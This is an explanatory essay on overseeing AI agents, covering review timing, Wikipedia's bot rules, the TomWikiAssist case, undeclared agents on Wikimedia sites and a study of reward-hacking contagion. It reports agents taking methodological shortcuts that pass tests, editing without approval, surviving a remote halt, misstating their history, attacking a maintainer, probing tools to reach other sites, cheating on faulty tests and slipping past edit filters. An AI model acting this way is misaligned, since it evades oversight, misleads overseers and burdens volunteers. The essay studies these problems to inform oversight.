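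In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai decides when to check an agent's work by considering who a mistake would harm. He lets the agent work without permission prompts on all his own code, but when it reviews a pull request for him, which affects other teams, he checks each item first. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

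### What to look at

Moving a check earlier doesn't help if the person doing it looks at the wrong thing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology lab that was testing coding agents on routine research tasks. They describe the difficulties of auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

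An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It used one fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the lab's test. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. The answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", so a reviewer who checked only the number before publication would have approved it.

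Reviewing agents' steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents by exchanging 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words.

Monitoring has to be faster, so people need a sign they can check at a glance. In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong with the data.

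But some mistakes don't show up in the plot. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without an error, and the plot looks plausible.

A warning could prevent the counting problem, but somebody has to think of it in advance. The lab compared short instructions, which let the agent choose its own method, with long ones that spelled out the steps. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions and cost more to run with long ones. Writing long instructions also takes up some of the time people hoped to save by using an agent.

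These examples come from one lab, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that a reviewer needs to see more than the final result. For the flies, a list of each fly's average would have quickly revealed the shortcut.

### Working out which changes to hold

Whether to hold a change depends on how much harm it would do before someone fixed it. A rough estimate is

expected harm = p × (h × t + L),

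where p is the chance that the change is bad, h is the harm it does per hour, t is the number of hours until someone fixes it, and L is the harm that remains after the fix. Holding the change costs the reviewer's time plus whatever people lose by waiting.

The table works this out for two changes by an agent, using invented numbers. The reviewer's time costs £60 an hour. The typo fix takes a minute to check, and the change to the payment code takes half an hour.

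| | Typo fix in internal notes | Change to payment code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is bad | 1% | 2% |
| Harm per hour | £0.50 | £500 |
| Hours until someone fixes it | 48 | 6 |
| Harm that remains after the fix | £0 | £2,000 |
| **Expected harm if published first** | **£0.24** | **£100** |
| Reviewer's time | £1 | £30 |
| Cost of waiting | £0 | £20 |
| **Cost of holding** | **£1** | **£50** |

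Holding the typo fix for review would cost the company £1 and prevent at most 24p of harm. Reviewing all 500 such fixes each day would take a reviewer more than eight hours. Premise 6 holds here, and the company should publish first.

For the payment code, holding costs £50 and would prevent £100 of harm if the reviewer caught every bad change. A reviewer who catches 70% prevents £70 of harm, so the review is still worthwhile. One who catches 13.6%, like the testers who saw a dangerous command, prevents less than £14. With these numbers, holding is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least half of the bad changes.

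The comparison is also valid only if nobody routinely checks changes after publication. If someone will read every change anyway, review takes the same time before or after publication, and the only drawback of holding a change is the delay. In that case, even the typo fix might as well wait, provided it doesn't block other people's edits.

The answer for the same code can change when waiting is expensive. Suppose the payment system is down, the shop is losing £2,000 an hour, and the agent has written a repair. Waiting four hours for a reviewer would cost £8,000, far more than the £100 of expected harm. The company should release the repair at once and have somebody review it while it runs, unless a bad repair could do far more damage than the table allows for.

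The company could also release an ordinary change to 5% of its customers first. This would cut the harm per hour to £25 and the lasting harm to £100. With fewer customers to complain, a fault might take 24 hours to find, but even then the expected harm would be 0.02 × (£25 × 24 + £100), or £14. A fault that affects only unusual orders might not show up in such a small group, though.

The hardest number to estimate is usually p, because a company rarely knows how many faults it has missed. The formula also gives only the average harm, so if a single change could ruin the company, it makes sense to hold it even when that average looks small.

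A more practical difficulty is telling which changes are typo fixes. Suppose the internal notes include a supplier's bank details, and an agent correcting spelling also changes a digit in the account number. If a colleague then sends £5,000 to the wrong account and the bank can't recover it, L is £5,000. A 1% chance of this error is an expected harm of £50, which easily justifies a minute of someone's time to check the edit.

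The edit summary would probably still be "fixed typos", so a program would have to check the diff instead. It would publish changes to most ordinary words but hold any change to a number, a name, a link or a word such as "not", which can reverse an instruction.

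## Approving, warning and blocking an editor

The seventh premise is that someone can correct or stop the author of a bad edit. A revert repairs the page but doesn't prevent the next bad edit, so Wikipedia has one procedure for correcting people and another for controlling bots. Neither procedure suits AI agents well. An agent can answer a warning politely, as a person might, and then repeat the mistake in its next session because nothing carried over from the earlier one.

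### How Wikipedia corrects people

Suppose a new editor keeps changing the bridge's opening year to the one his grandfather told him. A patroller reverts the edit and gives her reason in the edit summary, "1932 per county register". If he changes it again, she begins the series of warnings that can end in a block. Wikipedia's standard warnings have four levels. In the mildest, she assumes he meant well and explains the rule. In the sternest, she tells him he may lose the right to edit if he continues. A block can last a day or indefinitely, but he can usually still appeal on his discussion page.

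Explanations and warnings work only if whoever makes the next edit has read and cares about them. A block works even on someone who ignores every message, but it stops only the account. People are often reluctant to lose an account they have built up over years, but an operator can give an agent a new one in seconds.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

A bot can make thousands of edits before anyone warns its owner, so the English Wikipedia requires approval in advance. The owner files a public request that states their account, the bot's task and how often it will run. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, questions the owner and usually asks for a trial of, say, 50 edits, which anyone can inspect. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task only, so the owner of a link-repairing bot needs new approval before the bot starts changing dates. Owners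 have to answer complaints, and administrators can block a malfunctioning bot at once. Many owners also provide a page where other editors can switch the bot off.

An approved bot usually gets a bot flag on its account. According to Wikipedia's bot policy, the flag relaxes some of MediaWiki's technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the recent-changes feed by default. Patrollers can choose to display them. Approval therefore largely replaces patrol, because volunteers check the program and a sample of its work once and then mostly leave its edits alone.

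This is reasonable for a simple program, which does much the same thing on its five-thousandth page as on its fiftieth. Such a program can still go wrong, as when CyberBot II began deleting parts of the references it was supposed to repair. For an agent, the trial is weaker evidence, because 50 correct edits can't rule out an error rate of nearly 6% and show little about edits of another kind. The policy cancels approvals after two years without activity from the bot or its owner, but an agent can change overnight if its operator switches to a different model.

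### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including "Long Bets". *TomWikiAssist*, a report on the case in the newsletter The Wikipedian, describes that article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

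On 6 March, patrollers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and one left a first-level warning on the account's discussion page. The account replied that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude and added a notice to its profile page. In a blog post about the warning, the agent agreed that it should have disclosed this from the start (clawtom, *Being Flagged*). The post also mentions an earlier complaint about citation errors in the article on Constitutional AI, a method of training models. The agent fixed them the same day, so it could evidently respond to a specific correction.

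An administrator then blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot. A few days later, the same administrator asked the agent its purpose on the account's discussion page. The agent answered at length and gave what it said was its operator's full name. Wikipedia forbids editors to reveal each other's identities, but the rule doesn't cover an agent that names its own operator, perhaps incorrectly.

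Editors also tried to halt the agent remotely. This seemed to work at first, but a later attempt failed, apparently after the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a conduct complaint that accused an editor of harassment and of using a slur for robots, and described questions about its operator as an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. An administrator responded by revoking its access to its own discussion page.

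The agent went on to write about the block on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It called the block fair, because it had been editing "at scale" without approval, but objected to the questioning. It also wrote that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026). That conflicts with The Wikipedian's dates, by which it had been editing for less than a week.

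The operator, Bryan Jacobs, later came forward. Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important things and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. He called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what it would have done by itself.

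The patrollers stopped the account within days of its first edits. The Wikipedian judges that it caused far more trouble on its discussion page than in the encyclopedia. That trouble still made work for volunteers, because an agent can write a long complaint with almost no effort and people have to read it. Code reviewers have had the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the Python library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code, and that it later apologised.

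On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made AI-written edits to a range of articles, hid its location behind home internet connections and ignored warnings. An administrator blocked it too.

### Why the bot rules fitted badly

Wikipedia's bot rules suit programs that quickly make the same small change on many pages. In a discussion that began in February, some editors argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can work at a person's pace, as TomWikiAssist did, and still do harm. A rule based on high speed or volume would not cover such an agent.

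The agent would also have been hard to approve. Jacobs could have named himself as the owner, but volunteers can't test a task like "contribute to interesting articles" with 50 edits, because the next article might need different sources and judgement. If the group had approved the agent anyway and given it a bot flag, its new paragraphs would have disappeared from the default feed, although they needed more checking than a bot's link repairs.

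Neither problem arises with an agent that has a narrow job, such as repairing links. Volunteers could approve it and withhold the flag so that its edits stay in the feed. They would still have to find the agents whose operators never apply for approval.

### The guideline of March 2026

TomWikiAssist's new articles had already broken a guideline. The version editors adopted on 24 November 2025 told people not to use language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but didn't mention additions to existing articles.

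On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors replaced the existing rule with a broader one that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". The vote was 44 to 2, though Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* gives it as 40 to 2. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that cases involving language models had been overwhelming editors. Lebleu, the AI Cleanup co-founder who proposed the new wording, was also thinking of agents and told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that one can "run wild 24 hours per day".

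Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions. In both cases a person is responsible for the result, so neither exception allows an agent to edit by itself.

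The guideline also cautions editors against identifying AI text by style alone. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Bans Use Of AI-Generated Content* points out that the guideline offers no other method. The caution protects people who write like a chatbot, but without another method the ban is hard to enforce against anyone who denies using AI.

The ban saves patrollers a lot of time on declared AI edits, because they can revert a paragraph without opening its sources. But it also gives operators a reason not to declare their agents. Editors will remove a declared agent's text even if every sentence is correct, while undeclared text stays up unless someone notices it and has evidence beyond its style.

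Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, also opposes letting AI edit directly. He told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem is still "very, very bad", as Kitson reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). He sees a use for agents that alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. A person would then decide whether the news belonged in an article and write the edit. Wales cannot impose this, because Wikipedia's volunteers make its editorial rules.

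### The case for allowing disclosed AI edits

People who want a looser rule argue that patrollers should judge an edit by its sources, whoever wrote it. TomWikiAssist's agent made this case for itself in its post on the warning, reporting that it confirmed each paper's details in a database and compared factual claims with the sources it cited. The patroller had not checked those citations before leaving the warning. The agent also argued that disclosure would let reviewers decide how to check its work. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that Jacobs thought Wikipedia's community was burying its head in the sand.

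Some editors also see a place for AI, though a smaller one. Wikipedia's essay on using large language models responsibly accepts the ban on generated content but says competent editors can use the models for other purposes. Barkeep49, an influential editor who supported the guideline, told Adair he valued its recognition that the models have some use. David Lovett, another veteran editor, thought the guideline wasn't strict enough.

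The agent's argument would be stronger if someone else had done the checking. Databases can confirm that a paper exists and has the right title, but Wiki Education's staff found that AI text failed mostly because the cited sources didn't support the sentences. The only evidence that this agent had compared its sentences with their sources was its own statement.

If the operator had opened every source before the agent saved anything, that objection would be much weaker. There would also be less need for a new rule, because someone who has read the sources can write the paragraph herself and have a model suggest copyedits. Following the present guideline would then take her some extra time. A looser rule would save her that time but could make work for volunteers, who would have to find out which operators had read the sources. Wikipedia's project page on large language models refers to an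 informal social contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them.

### Agents that nobody had declared

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of an investigation into agents that it believed OpenAI had run on its sites. Almost all the edits were tests on practice pages, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation believed these were attempts to fetch data from other sites through the tool. Wikipedia allows approved and disclosed bots, but "none of those approvals were sought", according to the statement as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

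The agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, to reach other sites. They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's search service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that the agents had used its sites to coordinate.

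Reverting the edits would have been simple, but to warn the operator, the foundation first had to work out who it was. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, expressed concern about how much effort that took. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that her team began looking only after reading about similar activity elsewhere, by which time months had passed since the outage. An administrator could have blocked an account in the meantime, but this wouldn't have told OpenAI that its agents were misbehaving. On DSEWiki, the edits stopped only after OpenAI's staff had apparently found them.

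The foundation asked AI companies to accept responsibility for monitoring their agents and preventing harm. At a minimum, it wants non-profit website owners to be able to easily identify a company's systems and choose how those systems interact with their services. This would let a wiki admit one operator's agents, refuse another's, and know whom to contact about a bad edit, but it would work only with companies that cooperate.

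OpenAI did not answer Greig's request for comment. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) reports that, two days after the foundation's statement, the company said it was still investigating and had not established any effect on Wikimedia's service in May. This does not contradict the foundation, which had said only that the traffic might have contributed to the disruption.

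### What a correction can change

Suppose an agent adding opening years to articles about bridges guessed the year when the register left it blank, and its operator accepts that this was a mistake. Correcting a person usually corrects their next edit too, but with an agent, how long the correction lasts and which edits it affects depend on where someone makes it.

| What someone corrects | How | Later edits it can improve |
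|---|---|---|
| Session | The patroller writes to the agent while it is working | The rest of that session |
| Standing instructions | The operator adds "leave the year blank if no source gives it" | Every session that uses those instructions |
| Model | The developer trains it to guess less | Work by any operator who adopts the new version |
| Operator | The wiki persuades the operator to check the agents' work, or bans the operator | Work by all of that operator's agents |

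The patroller can herself correct the agent during the current session, but only if it reads her message. MediaWiki notifies people of new messages, but an agent that works through the API gets these notices only if its program checks for them. A block is harder to miss, because every attempt to save returns an error. Even if the agent reads the message, apologises and fixes the article, its next session may start without memory of the exchange.

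The operator could have the agent read its discussion page at the start of every session, so that the wiki's record serves as its memory. But anyone can write on that page, and an agent that obeyed every message there would also obey a vandal who told it to delete all the opening years. It would be safer for the operator to read the complaints and change the agent's standing instructions, though the operator would have to pay attention.

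Correcting the model would help the most people, but a patroller can't do it, and a single wrong year is unlikely to persuade a developer to try. A corrected model might also make other mistakes. In most cases, the operator is therefore the most useful person to contact. A wiki can ask the operator to change the agent's instructions, limit it to easier tasks or turn it off. The wiki can also ban an operator who refuses, but to enforce the ban it has to recognise the operator's next account.

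For the same reason, the agent's reply is weak evidence that the correction has worked. A patroller could ask the operator what has changed and then check edits from a later session. If the agent still guesses missing years, the correction did not last.

### When other agents see the rejected work

Correcting one agent may not be enough if others can see what it did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 20,111 agents across 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with tests it could run. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code that singled out the tests' inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. A cheating agent passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making its code return the wrong answer for that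 one input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file that showed the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

The system had accepted anything that passed the visible tests, so Vaid next had an AI reviewer read each submission and decide whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Vaid then showed each cheat in the file to another agent, along with the reviewer's decision. Of these 172 agents, 59 (34%) cheated too, so catching the cheats gave only partial protection. The rate was 94% when the cheats had been accepted, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the rejections helped.

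Withdrawing approval also helped only partly. When the file showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents cheated. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater reduced this to 68%.

Agents may treat acceptance as permission, but this doesn't explain why they copy rejected work. Vaid also suggests that they learn a method from the file. Every honest solution had failed the faulty test, but the cheat in the file passed it.

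Agents can learn bad methods from a wiki's page history, because a revert leaves the bad edit there for anyone to read. They have little reason to copy most bad edits, such as a wrong opening year, because they would gain nothing by it. The danger is greater when the edit solved a problem. If one agent gets a paragraph past an edit filter by misspelling a banned word, another agent with the same problem may find the trick in the history, even after a patroller has reverted the edit. In a codebase, the equivalent might be a commit that made the automatic checks pass by turning one of them off.

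Warnings worked better when they came early. In one experiment, the file contained an unlabeled cheat, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest teammate naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. But after a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. On a wiki, edits take effect before anyone can warn others about them. Agents might treat a live edit as accepted, though Vaid's experiments don't test this.

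Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept that share at 12%. No agent cheated on the second problem.

The results on memory are more encouraging. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the bad influence disappeared when the session ended. A patroller's correction could be lost in the same way, but Vaid didn't test corrections.

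The first 14 experiments all used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An operator's choice of model may therefore matter more than how reviewers label rejected work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved code with a faulty test, so the percentages don't predict how often agents would copy each other on a wiki.

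Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop others from copying it. If a wiki's administrators routinely hid the text of reverted edits, agents would have fewer tricks to copy, but ordinary patrollers could no longer read those edits when checking what else an editor had done.
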